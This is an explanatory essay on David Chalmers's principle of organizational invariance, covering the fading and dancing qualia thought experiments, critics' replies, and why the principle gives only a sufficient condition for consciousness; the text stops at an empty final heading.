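# Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance and the search for a necessary and sufficient condition for consciousness

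## What does the principle of organizational invariance say?

The principle of organizational invariance, which the Australian philosopher David Chalmers put forward in the mid-1990s, is the thesis that a system's conscious experience depends on how its parts act on one another and not on what they are made of. If the thesis is true, silicon chips with exactly the organization of a human brain would have the same experiences as the brain. It therefore bears on whether a machine, or a computer simulation of a brain, could be conscious. It also invites a search for a test that would sort every physical system into the conscious and the unconscious, though the principle itself is not such a test. Turning it into one is difficult because a condition loose enough to count a simulated brain as conscious tends to count rocks and clocks as conscious too.

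### Experience and its physical basis

People use the word "consciousness" for being awake, paying attention and being able to report one's own thoughts. Chalmers, in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), sets these abilities aside because describing the right mechanism would explain each of them. His subject is experience, such as the felt quality of redness, the sound of a clarinet or the smell of mothballs. Philosophers call these felt qualities "qualia". Chalmers describes what they have in common with a phrase from Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), which counts an organism as conscious if and only if there is "something that it is like to be that organism". Nagel assumed that bats have experiences, even though no human can imagine what it is like for a bat to perceive by sonar.

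Most philosophers and scientists accept that experience has some kind of physical basis. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) separates two questions about it. The first, which physicalists and dualists dispute, is whether experience is nothing over and above the physical process or is tied to it by a law of nature, comparable to the law of gravity. The second is which physical properties experience depends on. Some writers have proposed biochemical properties and others quantum-mechanical ones. Chalmers's answer, the principle of organizational invariance, is that experience depends on functional organization.

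Roughly, the principle is that if a system has conscious experiences, any other system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, will have qualitatively identical experiences. Experiences are qualitatively identical if they feel the same. If two such systems look at a ripe tomato, they have separate experiences, but the red is the same in each. The principle therefore rules out a functional duplicate that has no experiences, as well as one that sees blue where the original sees red.

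### Functional organization

A functional organization is an abstract pattern of cause and effect among the parts of a system, usually together with the system's inputs and outputs. Chalmers specifies one by giving three things:

- a number of components;
- for each component, a number of possible states;
- rules of dependency, which give each component's next state from the present states of all the components and the inputs, and which give the outputs in the same way.

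The specification leaves open what the components and states are. A physical system realizes the organization when it divides into the right number of parts, each with the right number of states, and the causal relations among those parts match the rules.

A toy network illustrates this. It has one input, one output and three components, A, B and C, each of which is either on or off at each time step. An engineer could build it from three somewhat idealized neurons, where "on" means that the neuron fires during a given hundredth of a second. She could also build it from three relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes, with a timer that lets all three change position together once a second.

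| Part | On at the next step exactly when | Built from neurons | Built from switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the input or C is on now | a sensory fibre or C makes A fire | a push button or C's contacts power A's magnet |
| B | A is on now | A makes B fire | A's contacts power B's magnet |
| C | B is on now and A is off now | B makes C fire unless A inhibits it | B's contacts power C's magnet, through a contact that opens when A is on |
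| Output | C is on now | C makes a muscle fibre twitch | C's contacts light a lamp |

Suppose everything is off and the input comes on for a single step. A pulse then circulates from A to B to C and back to A, and the output comes on at every third step. If the input stays on instead, A and B come on and stay on, C never comes on, and there is no output. Both devices behave this way. One twitches a muscle and the other lights a lamp a hundred times more slowly, but the pattern of dependence is the same. Chalmers allows duplicates to run much faster or slower than the original.

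The rules also cover situations that may never come up. Three components with two states each have eight combinations, and the input can be on or off in each, which makes sixteen cases. In some of these, B and C are both on. The network can start in such a state but can't reach it by running, because B comes on only if A was on a step earlier, and C only if A was off. The rules still determine what would happen next. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) requires that a system be such that it would make the right transition from every state in the specification, whether or not that state ever occurs.

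Two systems can also follow the same table of states and still differ in organization. Imagine a single drum with eight positions, one for each combination of A, B and C, and a mechanism that turns it according to the sixteen cases. The drum follows the same table as the network and gives the same outputs, but it has one part with eight states, whereas the network has three parts that act on one another. Early functionalists, who identified a mental state with its place in a machine's table of transitions, would have had no reason to treat the two differently. Ma and Kanai (2026) point out in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that Chalmers's principle also requires the same causal pattern among the internal states.

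Chalmers also calls this pattern the causal topology of a system. A property is an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the causal topology. Such changes can include moving or stretching the system, swapping a neuron for a chip that does the same local job, or replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one. Most properties do not survive all such changes. An aeroplane on the ground can keep its causal topology, but it is no longer flying. If metal parts that interacted in the same pattern gradually replaced the digestive organs, eventually nothing would be breaking down food. Chalmers also gives the example of a tube of toothpaste, which stops being one if someone squashes it into a sphere or fills it with peanut butter. He makes the bold claim that experience, unlike these properties, is an organizational invariant.

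### Grain and corresponding states

Any system has many functional organizations, depending on how finely one divides it. Described very coarsely, the toy network has two states. It is "quiet" when all three components are off and "active" otherwise. Input switches it from quiet to active, and it then stays active forever. A mousetrap has the same two-state organization, since a touch takes it from set to sprung and it stays sprung. But the network also produces an output at every third step, and nothing about the mousetrap corresponds to that. The coarse description leaves out the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

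Brains raise the same problem on a larger scale. One could probably describe the two hemispheres as a system of two interacting components, and plenty of simple devices would fit that description. Chalmers therefore requires a grain fine enough to fix all of a system's behavioural capacities and dispositions, including what it would do in circumstances that never arise. For a brain, he thinks the level of individual neurons is probably fine enough. A coarser level might do, and in his book *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) does not rule out the need for a finer one. If the glial cells that surround the neurons turn out to play a real part in the processing, they count as components too.

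The principle specifies the relevant level of detail by its connection with behaviour. That level may not also be the one that determines experience, so the principle is less precise than it looks. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, sympathize with the principle and try to define "same organization" more precisely. They consider having the same inputs and outputs too weak a criterion, because very different mechanisms can share them, and a particle-by-particle copy too strong, because not every biological detail need matter. The right level lies somewhere between the two, and they regard the choice of a criterion for identifying it as an open question.

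The principle also requires the two systems to be in corresponding states at the time in question. A man's twin might have a brain with the same components and the same rules of dependency, but if the man is awake and the twin is asleep, they are not having the same experiences. In the toy case, the neural network and the relay network do not match at a moment when the pulse is at A in one and at B in the other. Chalmers calls two systems functional isomorphs when they share their fine-grained organization and are in corresponding states. According to the principle, every functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to those of the original.

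### How strong the claim is

Chalmers means this as a claim about the laws of nature, not about what logic or the meaning of words requires. *The Conscious Mind* illustrates the difference with several examples. A male vixen is logically impossible because a vixen is by definition female, while a flying telephone is logically possible. Natural possibility is narrower and includes only what could happen without breaking any actual law of nature. For example, the pressure p of one mole of an ideal gas obeys the law pV = KT, where V is its volume, T its temperature and K a constant. In our world, the volume and temperature determine the pressure with natural necessity. A universe where K is larger, and the same gas has a higher pressure at the same volume and temperature, is still logically possible.

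Chalmers holds that experience depends on functional organization in the way that pressure depends on volume and temperature. He accepts that one can coherently conceive of a functional isomorph of a person with no experience, but he denies that one ever occurs in nature. Nagel had left room for this position two decades earlier. He thought the concept of experience did not rule out robots that behave like people and feel nothing. In a footnote, he added that perhaps no such robots could actually exist, but that nobody could discover this just by analysing the concept.

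Chalmers calls his view nonreductive functionalism. Reductive functionalists believe that being conscious simply is being in the right functional state, which implies the principle. Chalmers holds that organization determines experience, but that experience may still be something beyond that organization. This fits his property dualism, on which experience is a basic feature of the world with its own laws connecting it to physical processes. It fits some forms of physicalism equally well, so a reader can assess the principle without first settling the mind-body problem. His main arguments for it, the "fading qualia" and "dancing qualia" thought experiments about replacing neurons with chips, are meant to show only that it holds by natural necessity. These arguments remain in dispute. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* reports that the philosophers Peter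 Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block aim to undercut the argument from neuron replacement.

The principle also leaves open whether anyone could build a silicon isomorph of a brain. Chalmers concedes in a note to *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* that technical obstacles might make this impossible. In that case the principle would still be true, but there would be no silicon brain for it to apply to.

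### A condition that starts from a known case

Philosophers describe claims like this one in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the example of a Cockney, who by tradition is anyone born within earshot of Bow Bells, the bells of a church in the City of London. Being born in London is necessary for being a Cockney, since nobody born elsewhere is one, but it is not sufficient, because most of London is out of earshot. Being born in the house next to the church guarantees that someone is a Cockney, so it is sufficient, but it is not necessary, because other houses are in earshot too. Being born within earshot is both necessary and sufficient, so a person is a Cockney if and only if he or she was born there.

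Nagel's remark about bats is already an "if and only if", but it explains what the word "conscious" means and gives no physical test for applying it. Chalmers's principle does mention something physical, and what it supplies is a sufficient condition. Spelled out, it has this form:

*For any systems x and y, if x has an experience of a certain kind and y is a functional isomorph of x, then y has an experience of the same kind.*

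The principle lets us draw a conclusion about y only if we are already given x's experiences. Chalmers takes that premise from observation: he himself is conscious, or at any rate some biological systems are. The principle then implies that every isomorph of a conscious system is conscious too. It resembles the rule that anyone born in the same room as a Cockney is a Cockney. The rule is true, and it is useful if we know of one Cockney, but a person could apply it for years without learning that a Cockney is someone born within earshot of Bow bells. Similarly, the principle doesn't tell us what sort of organization gives rise to experience, which Chalmers lists among the questions he leaves unanswered.

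Isomorphism is symmetric, so the principle implies that two isomorphs are either both conscious or both not conscious. This holds for the neural network and the relay network when they are isomorphs, but the principle does not determine whether either is conscious.

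## Do the neuron-replacement arguments show that the same organization is sufficient?

Critics of the principle of organizational invariance often describe an isomorph that seems too strange to be conscious. Ned Block imagined the population of China reproducing a brain's organization, and John Searle imagined water pipes doing the same. Chalmers answers that a hundred billion neurons would seem an equally unlikely source of experience if nobody knew they produce it. Since neither side can win by appealing to what seems strange, he offers two thought experiments about replacing a brain piece by piece.

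"Fading Qualia" is an argument against absent qualia, the possibility that an isomorph of a conscious person has no experience. "Dancing Qualia" is mainly an argument against inverted qualia, the possibility that the isomorph has a different kind of experience, such as blue where the person sees red. In both, Chalmers supposes that the principle is false and works out a consequence that he finds very hard to believe. He does not call either argument a proof. An opponent can accept the consequence, and Chalmers aims to show how implausible that position would be.

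### Fading Qualia

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms in front of him, a shouting crowd around him and a throbbing headache. The argument has seven steps.

1. Suppose the laws of nature allow a functional isomorph of him that has no experience, and that this is because it has silicon chips instead of neurons. Call it Robot.
2. A series of systems leads from Chalmers to Robot. In each, one more chip has taken over the local job of one more neuron. The organization stays the same throughout, so every system in the series behaves as Chalmers does and says what he would say.
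3. Chalmers has vivid experiences and Robot has none. Somewhere along the series, experience must either vanish at a single step or fade over many steps.
4. It is implausible that replacing one neuron could wipe out a whole field of vivid experience.
5. If experience fades instead, some system in the middle, called Joe, has faint experiences but sincerely describes them as vivid.
6. It is implausible that a conscious and fully rational being could be so wrong about its own experience.
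7. The supposition in step 1 is therefore probably false, and Robot is conscious.

The first chip needs transducers, devices that convert the electrical and chemical signals from neighbouring neurons into digital ones and convert the chip's output back. Once a second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. Biochemistry soon remains only at the edges of the silicon regions, and by the end it plays no essential role.

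Chalmers defends step 4 by arguing that a sudden loss of experience would require a jump in the laws of nature unlike any other we know. Swapping one neuron back and forth could then make a whole field of experience blink on and off. The location of the jump, whether at 50 percent neurons or 25 percent, would also be arbitrary. Chalmers points out that even in physical systems where a tiny cause has a large effect, the effect varies continuously with the cause. Such systems have intermediate cases, which for experience would mean fading.

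Joe, the intermediate case, sees tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red, and he hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. He still exclaims about the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. If having a belief is a matter of how a system functions, he also believes what he says. When experience fades in ordinary life, as when someone falls asleep, the person's abilities fade too. A dog probably has poorer colour experience than a human, and it is also worse at telling colours apart. Joe, however, can still distinguish all the shades that Chalmers can.

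In Searle's version of the middle of the series, the patient realizes that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient could form this horrified thought. His remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, when they supported thoughts about basketball, and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced did. The new belief would have to be independent of everything happening in the system.

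Some real people are badly wrong about their experience. Patients with Anton syndrome insist that they can see when they are blind. Chalmers does not count them as counterexamples to step 6 because their capacity to form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. Block thinks this begs the question. On a natural understanding of "damage", something has gone wrong in Joe, since the processes he uses to introspect are misfiring. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because he functions like a healthy person, but the argument was supposed to show that functioning settles such matters.

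Some theorists accept that experience would fade. Integrated information theory measures consciousness by how far the causal influences within a physical system form a single whole. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that two of the theory's defenders, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, are committed to gradual fading when software-simulated neurons replace real ones. An advocate of the theory who underwent the procedure would keep insisting that he was conscious, even after the theory implied that he was not.

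### Dancing Qualia

The Fading Qualia argument does not rule out inverted experience. If the silicon isomorph sees blue where Chalmers sees red, the systems in between can have intermediate colour experiences that are as vivid and finely differentiated as those systems claim, so none of them makes Joe's mistake. They only apply the word "red" to a different experience, and anyone who takes inversion seriously already accepts that this is possible.

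For inverted qualia, Chalmers needs an argument that puts both experiences into one head.

1. Suppose that Chalmers and a silicon isomorph are looking at the same apple, and that he sees red while it sees blue.
2. Compare the systems in which 0, 10, 20 percent and so on of the brain is silicon. Ten steps lead from red to blue, and they cannot all be too small to notice. Some two neighbouring systems, which differ in at most a tenth of their makeup, therefore have noticeably different experiences.
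3. For simplicity, let these two be Chalmers, who sees red, and a system called Bill, who sees blue. Bill has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has a group of neurons, and they are otherwise alike.
4. A surgeon installs a copy of Bill's circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup. A switch determines whether the neurons or the chips act on the rest of the brain.
5. When the switch is set to the chips, Chalmers is physically almost the same as Bill, so he sees blue. Flipping the switch back and forth makes red and blue "dance" before his eyes.
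6. His functional organization is the same in both positions. He goes on acting and judging just as he would have done without the flip, and he notices nothing.
7. It is extremely implausible that a rational person's experience could change so much while he is paying attention without his being able to notice.

Both circuits receive the same signals the whole time, so they are in corresponding states when the switch flips. The argument also works against absent qualia. If the series runs from vivid experience to none, some neighbouring pair must again differ noticeably, and the switch would take Chalmers back and forth between the two. In 1995 he found this more convincing against absent qualia than the Fading Qualia argument, because the change would be sudden and directly in the subject's experience.

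He concedes several loopholes:

- **Speed.** A circuit that runs a thousand times too slowly will not work in a normal brain. An experimenter could first slow down the whole brain to match, but that leaves open the possibility that the change of speed itself inverts experience.
- **History.** Flipping a switch cannot change where someone was born. Dancing Qualia therefore cannot exclude the possibility that a person born in the Southern Hemisphere sees green where a physical twin from the north sees red.
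- **Very mild inversion.** Nine shades might lie between a dark red and a slightly darker one, with no two neighbouring shades distinguishable. A person would then be unable to notice any of the ten steps.
- **Unattended experience.** Colours at the edge of the visual field might change without the person noticing.

Chalmers finds all of these possibilities arbitrary. It would be odd if organization fixed the colours someone attends to and something else fixed the colours at the edges. He could reduce the problem of mild inversion by using larger steps, but a switch that replaced half the brain might create a new person, who could hardly be expected to notice a change. He thinks replacing 20 or 25 percent might be safe. If colour experience depends mostly on one small area of the visual cortex, a single swap could replace that whole area. Otherwise a small inversion remains possible, which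 he considers unthreatening. But he states the principle in terms of qualitatively identical experiences, and if a small inversion is possible, the argument would support only very similar ones.

### Whether to trust the reports

Chalmers thinks that carrying out the switching experiment would be pointless, because the subject would certainly report a constant shade of red. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) regards this certainty as a reason to give such reports no weight. The same causes will produce the same words whether or not experience continues, so gradual replacement may be a case where introspection fails.

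*An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), a blog post by Schwitzgebel, illustrates this with a deliberately crude model. Suppose that a single module handles introspection, and that it uses signals from the visual areas at the back of the brain to detect whether an experience of red is occurring. A surgeon replaces those areas with chips that send the module the same signals as before. If the experience of red has gone, the module will still report it. Similarly, if a device between a person and a red tree converts the red light into green, he will mistake the tree for a green one even though his eyesight is still excellent.

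Schwitzgebel also considers the argument's audience, people who doubt that Robot is conscious. They already disbelieve Robot's claims to have vivid experiences, and presumably also those of the system with one neuron left. Chalmers needs them to trust Joe, who is somewhere in the middle of the series and makes the same claims for the same functional reasons. They could extend their trust in ordinary people down the series towards Robot, or their distrust of Robot up the series towards ordinary people, and nothing in the set-up favours either choice.

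Chalmers distinguishes Robot from Joe. If Robot has no experience, there is in a sense nobody there to be wrong, whereas Joe is conscious and has a false view of his own mind. We know of no rational, attentive person who is that badly wrong about their own experience. But everyone whose introspection we have relied on had a brain made entirely of neurons, so their accuracy is weak evidence about half-silicon brains unless we already assume that the material makes no difference.

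Chalmers's better reply concerns ordinary brains. The molecules in a brain change all the time while its functioning stays roughly constant. If experience depended on physical details that make no difference to function, everyone's qualia might be dancing right now. We dismiss this because we assume we would notice. According to Chalmers, someone who gives up that assumption in Joe's case can no longer rely on it in everyday life.

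This reply works well against the view that any physical detail might matter, but less well against the view that experience requires living neural tissue. A neuron that exchanges some of its molecules is still a neuron, so a biological theorist has a reason to treat normal turnover differently from replacement with silicon. That theorist has to accept that Joe would be deceived, but Schwitzgebel has at least explained how the deception would happen.

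### Experience without a sharp boundary

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, goes further and denies that the series has to contain anyone like Joe. He starts from a biological theory on which a vivid experience of the game simply is a certain brain-wide pattern of neural activity. The pattern stays the same throughout the replacement, but it becomes doubtful whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity, since more and more of the active material is silicon.

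He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle in which admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle is there, but it is never a bronze of anyone else. Likewise, there may be a stage at which it is indeterminate whether the patient has the original vivid experience, but he determinately does not have a different one. On this account nobody sees the uniforms as pale pink, so nobody mistakes pale pink for bright red.

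A simplified example shows how this also avoids a sudden disappearance. Suppose there are three reasonable standards for what counts as a brain, which require that at least 30, 50 or 70 percent of the active cells be neurons. Under supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true by every reasonable standard, false if it is false by every one, and otherwise neither. A system with 60 percent neurons has a brain by two of the standards, so it is indeterminate whether it has one. At 40 percent, it has a brain by only one standard, so this is still indeterminate. For any single replacement, the statement that the system was conscious before it and not after it is true by at most one of the three standards, so it never counts as true under supervaluationism.

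It is still true by every standard that there is a cut-off *somewhere*. Some philosophers, known as epistemicists, also believe that every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can discover. Mogensen offers them a second analogy, in which he writes the same sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly with the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. In the same way, the physical basis of an experience might degrade while what the experience presents stays vivid until the experience ends. The analogy makes an abrupt loss easier to understand. But whether faint marks amount to a sentence depends partly on readers and their conventions, and whether a patient is in pain does not seem to depend on anything like that.

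The order of replacement causes a further difficulty. If the surgeon begins with all the neurons that encode visual information, one might expect a biological theorist to say that the patient still hears the crowd but no longer sees anything. He would then be blind without knowing it, and Chalmers's argument would apply again. Mogensen answers with neural holism, the view that the activity that encodes sounds gives rise to experience only as part of an overarching pattern of brain activity. On this view, the patient either keeps or loses the whole experience, or it is indeterminate which. People who are blind because of brain damage differ from this patient because the overarching pattern in their brains, though it leaves out visual information, is still entirely neural.

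Mogensen grants that both of his assumptions are controversial. Chalmers has the intuition that there are no borderline cases of consciousness. Mogensen responds that evolution led from single cells to humans in small steps, so it is not credible that experience began at a sharp first moment. He adds that what counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so insisting that consciousness has no borderline cases is close to assuming that biological theories of consciousness are false.

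Holism is easier to reject, but Chalmers is in a poor position to reject it, because in work with Tim Bayne he accepted a similar view about experience itself, on which the parts of a person's total experience are conscious only because the whole is. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory gives a reason to deny holism, since it holds that local activity in the visual areas is enough for visual experience. But on his theory, a person may have such experience without being able to report it, which undermines step 6 of Fading Qualia. Mogensen allows that there may be other reasons to reject holism.

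Dancing Qualia does not obviously rule out Mogensen's account. On that account, the switch at worst turns a vivid experience into none, never into a faint one, and no subject then remains who fails to notice the change. Mogensen has thus given biological theorists a consistent reply, though no evidence that their theories are true. The reply does not help someone who believes that the silicon isomorph is conscious and sees blue. That person needs to explain how one definite experience changes into another, and only Dancing Qualia addresses that case.

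### A change that nobody experiences

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, think Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They argue that flipping the switch may change the experience without anyone experiencing a change. Similarly, if a radio station hands over from a presenter in a warm studio to one in a cold studio, the temperature around whoever is on air drops, but neither presenter feels it drop.

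Van Heuveln and colleagues call the man with his original visual cortex CarboBob, and the man with the silicon visual cortex SiliBob. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob sees a blue one. The visual cortex is part of what does the seeing, so the rest of the brain is not an inner observer that receives first red and then blue from whichever cortex is connected. Van Heuveln and colleagues do not claim that CarboBob and SiliBob are two people, since there is no agreed way to count people in such a case. They ask only whether the newly connected system experiences a change, and they give three arguments that it does not.

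One concerns memory. To notice a change, SiliBob has to compare how the apple looks now with how it looked a moment ago. Remembering a colour probably uses some of the same machinery in the visual cortex as seeing it, and in SiliBob that machinery is silicon. He therefore remembers the apple as blue too, so he doesn't notice a change.

In another argument, every flip of the switch creates a copy of the whole brain in the other material and destroys the old brain. SiliBob would then be exactly the same even if CarboBob had never existed, so it is hard to see how he could experience a difference between them. The third argument generalizes this point. Experience depends on a system's physical state, and SiliBob's physical state after the flip is the same as if he had been connected all along. If he would experience no change had he always been connected, he experiences none after the flip.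 Chalmers can hardly object that the past makes the difference, since he finds it implausible that distant history could affect experience except through present physical structure.

Chalmers can object to the whole-brain version. He limits the replacement to about a tenth of the brain because a bigger one might produce a new person. A patient with a new circuit in a tenth of his brain seems to be the same person, and if he is, his experience of the apple really has changed from red to blue. The argument from memory explains why the patient misses the change, but Chalmers already agrees that the patient would miss it. Chalmers finds it incredible that experience could change in this way without a matching change in judgement, and if the patient is a single subject, he now has a false memory as well.

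The objection still significantly weakens the Dancing Qualia argument. Failing to notice a vivid change from red to blue sounds absurd because we imagine comparing the blue with a red we still remember. If the switch also alters the memory, there is no remembered red to compare, and the failure is much less surprising. This doesn't explain Joe's error in the Fading Qualia argument, because he is wrong about what he is experiencing now. Chalmers originally thought Dancing Qualia was the stronger argument, but Mogensen notes that by 2010 he considered Fading Qualia stronger.

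### Could anything but a neuron do a neuron's job?

All these objections grant that a chip could replace a neuron. Rosa Cao, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Block doubt this, and *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* agrees with them. A neuron does much more than add up incoming pulses and fire. The length of its branches affects how fast signals travel, and small differences in timing can have large consequences. Its membrane contains tens of thousands of ion channels, tiny pores that respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes through the membrane and acts on structures inside the cell. Blood flow and glial cells influence the neuron's activity, and some changes build up inside it for a long time before they affect its firing. A replacement would have to respond to all of this in the same way, and perhaps only another biological neuron could.

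Chalmers answers that this would not refute the principle, because the principle is a conditional and there would be no silicon isomorphs for it to apply to. Similarly, a rule that anyone who runs a marathon in under an hour will win a prize is not false just because nobody can run that fast.

The objection may still weaken the *argument* for the principle. Fading Qualia is about what the laws of nature allow, so it requires a series of systems that could really occur. If those laws rule out every brain that is part neuron and part chip, it is unclear what we can learn by asking what such a brain would experience. Chalmers responds that gradual replacement must be possible between at least some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary if the principle held only for those. That is reasonable, but the clearest examples may be pairs that hardly differ, such as two brains with slightly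 different neurons. Extending the principle from them to very different materials would then rest on the assumption that nature is simple rather than on the thought experiment.

The objection also affects how widely the principle applies. If a brain's behavioural dispositions depend on the chemistry inside its cells, its fine-grained organization includes that chemistry. Few things other than brains would share that organization, so the principle would seldom apply.

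Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober nevertheless believe that consciousness can arise in very different materials. They think it unlikely that, of all the behaviourally sophisticated species in the universe, only those with our chemistry are conscious. Their reasoning does not support the principle of organizational invariance, because the aliens they have in mind would probably differ from us in organization as well as chemistry.

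### How much support survives

The neuron-replacement arguments make the principle more plausible but do not establish it. The case against absent qualia is the stronger part. Anyone who thinks that a silicon isomorph would have no experience has to accept a conscious being who is badly wrong about his own mind, an abrupt loss of experience, or Mogensen's combination of vagueness and holism. This gives someone with no prior view a reason to favour the principle. But someone who has independent reasons to believe that consciousness is biological can accept one of these consequences, since they already accept that Robot would wrongly claim to be conscious.

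The case against inverted qualia is weaker because it depends on Dancing Qualia alone, which assumes that one subject has both experiences and ought to be able to compare them. There is therefore more support for the claim that the same organization is sufficient for *some* experience than for the claim that it is sufficient for exactly the *same* experience.

None of the critics has shown that the principle is false. Van Heuveln and colleagues take no position on it, and Schwitzgebel writes that he does not disagree with the conclusion of Fading Qualia. The principle remains a reasonable hypothesis about isomorphs, and how likely one finds it will depend largely on how closely one expects experience and thought to change together.

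## Why does Chalmers claim only sufficiency, and what would a full criterion have to do?

Even if the neuron-replacement arguments succeed completely, they support only the claim that if two systems have the same fine-grained organization and one of them is conscious, then they have the same experience. The converse, that two systems with the same experience have the same fine-grained organization, does not follow, because systems with different organizations could still have the same experience.

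In the main text of the two chapters of *The Conscious Mind* that defend the principle and look beyond it, Chalmers does not say outright whether the same organization is also necessary for consciousness. But he finds it entirely plausible that mice are conscious, and no mouse is a functional isomorph of a human, so he cannot think that consciousness requires our organization.

### Conscious systems with different organizations

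Functional isomorphism is such a strict condition that probably no two people have ever met it. A system's fine-grained organization determines all its behavioural dispositions, so two systems that would behave differently in even one situation cannot be isomorphs. If one identical twin would laugh at a certain joke and the other would not, their brains differ either in organization or in present state.

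Isomorphs must also be in corresponding states. A woman at noon is not an isomorph of herself one second later, because by then many of her neurons are in different states. If all conscious systems had to be isomorphs of one another, a woman who was conscious at noon would not be conscious a second later.

The death of a single neuron also changes the brain's organization, because a description at the level of neurons begins with the number of components. Nobody thinks losing one neuron ends a person's consciousness.

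Under a coarser description, some losses would make no difference. Suppose the toy network from earlier had two copies of part B in parallel, and C responded if either was on. Removing one copy would not change the output, and an engineer could describe both versions as three-part systems by counting the pair as a single part. Other losses do affect behaviour. If a neuron fires only when at least three of its neighbours do, and one neighbour dies, it will no longer fire in some situations. In some of these the person may act differently, so any description fine enough to determine her dispositions has to reflect the loss.

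These examples show that conscious systems do not all share one organization. Showing that two systems with exactly the same *experience* can differ in organization is harder, since someone could reply that no two people have the same experience. But much of a brain's organization seems to have no bearing on experience. Chalmers observes that only a small amount of the information in human cognitive processing seems to correspond to anything in conscious experience. Two people might look at the same blue sky and have the same experience, yet differ in the unconscious processes that keep them upright, or in how they would approach a crossword tomorrow. This is not a proof, because nobody can compare their experiences directly. But a defender of the converse has to believe that every such difference is reflected in experience, and there is little reason to believe that.

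### What the replacement arguments leave out

Both replacement arguments depend on keeping the organization the same. Joe, the man with half his neurons replaced, would be wrong about his faded experience only because his judgements stay the same. When organization changes, judgements can change with it. A series of systems leading from a human to a bat would pass through creatures with less and less ability to form judgements about their experience, so experience could fade along the way without any of them being mistaken about it.

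Chalmers extends the argument slightly. He points out that the principle alone is compatible with a "solipsistic thesis", on which only his organization gives rise to experience. He then imagines his organization changing gradually while he remains rational and keeps most of his beliefs about his experience. If his experience disappeared during the change, there would again be a conscious person who was badly wrong about his own experience. Chalmers therefore thinks experience would very likely survive.

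A series like this could plausibly lead from Chalmers's brain to that of any other articulate adult. It is useful only while the systems have beliefs about their own experience, so it does not extend to newborn babies or flies. The objections to Fading Qualia also apply to it. Even if it works, an argument of this kind can only add to the systems we count as conscious. It cannot show that a rock is *not* conscious, but a full criterion has to determine whether rocks are conscious.

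Chalmers argues that a program simulating a brain neuron by neuron would produce a conscious mind, but he leaves open which other programs would. He also leaves open which organizations give rise to experience, how simple an organization can be before experience vanishes, and how to predict the character of an experience from its physical basis.

Chalmers also denies that the principle is a fundamental law. It amounts to an enormous collection of laws, each connecting one complex organization with one kind of experience, and he thinks basic laws about anything so complicated would be odd. The basic laws of physics concern simple features such as mass and charge, and he expects the basic laws of consciousness to connect experience with similarly simple physical features. The principle should then follow from those laws, much as regularities about gases follow from the laws governing particles.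 His own proposals involve information and awareness, which is roughly the availability of information for controlling behaviour.

### A criterion that comes for free

There is a cheap way to turn the principle into a necessary and sufficient condition. Suppose that the principle is true, and that every conscious system has some fine-grained functional organization and is in some state of it. Now collect every combination of organization and state that a conscious system has, or could have under the actual laws of nature. Call this collection S. Then:

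*A system is conscious if and only if its combination of organization and state belongs to S.*

If a system is conscious, its combination is in S by the definition of S. Conversely, any system whose combination is in S is an isomorph of some actual or possible conscious system, so by the principle it is also conscious.

Chalmers comes close to stating the extra assumption. He writes that for every physical system that gives rise to experience, there is some organization such that anything realizing it must have the same experience. The assumption would fail if something without interacting parts could be conscious, but it is otherwise modest. A defender of the principle therefore needs little further argument to reach a full criterion.

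This criterion is useless. It would sort systems correctly without identifying what makes them conscious, just as a list of every building within earshot of Bow Bells would sort Cockneys correctly without mentioning the bells. S is worse than such a list, because nobody can compile it without already knowing which systems are conscious. Even one entry would be too long to write out. Chalmers calculates that for a simplified brain with a billion parts and ten states per part, the number of transitions to specify is a one followed by a billion zeros.

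Rival theories can produce the same kind of criterion. A biologist who believes that exact physical duplicates have the same experiences could collect every complete physical state that a conscious being could be in. But she would not learn from this collection whether the neurons, the chemistry or the organization was responsible for consciousness. The task is to say what the members of S have in common, without listing them or using the word "conscious".

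### Three different targets

Writers who ask for a criterion of consciousness may want an answer to any of these questions:

- **Is a system conscious at all?** The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the task of sorting conscious from unconscious systems the "pretty-hard problem". He contrasts it with what Chalmers named the "hard problem", which is why physical processes give rise to any experience.
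- **Does a system have a particular experience?** For example, we might ask whether it sees red or has a toothache.
- **Do two systems have the same experience?** This asks for a relation between systems and need not involve describing what either of them feels.

A complete theory of particular experiences would answer all three questions, because if we knew every experience that each system had, we would also know which systems had any and which had the same ones. A test for sameness would show only whether two systems had the same experiences, without identifying what those experiences were.

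Such a test would be more useful in combination with a known case. Chalmers knows what he experiences when he looks at a tomato, so he could use the test to find every other system with that experience. But he could not use it to find out whether bats are conscious. A bat's experience of sonar presumably matches none of his, and a rock has no experience to match, so the test would give the same result for both.

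Even if someone turned Chalmers's principle into a complete test for sameness of experience, the pretty-hard problem would remain.

### Too liberal or too chauvinist

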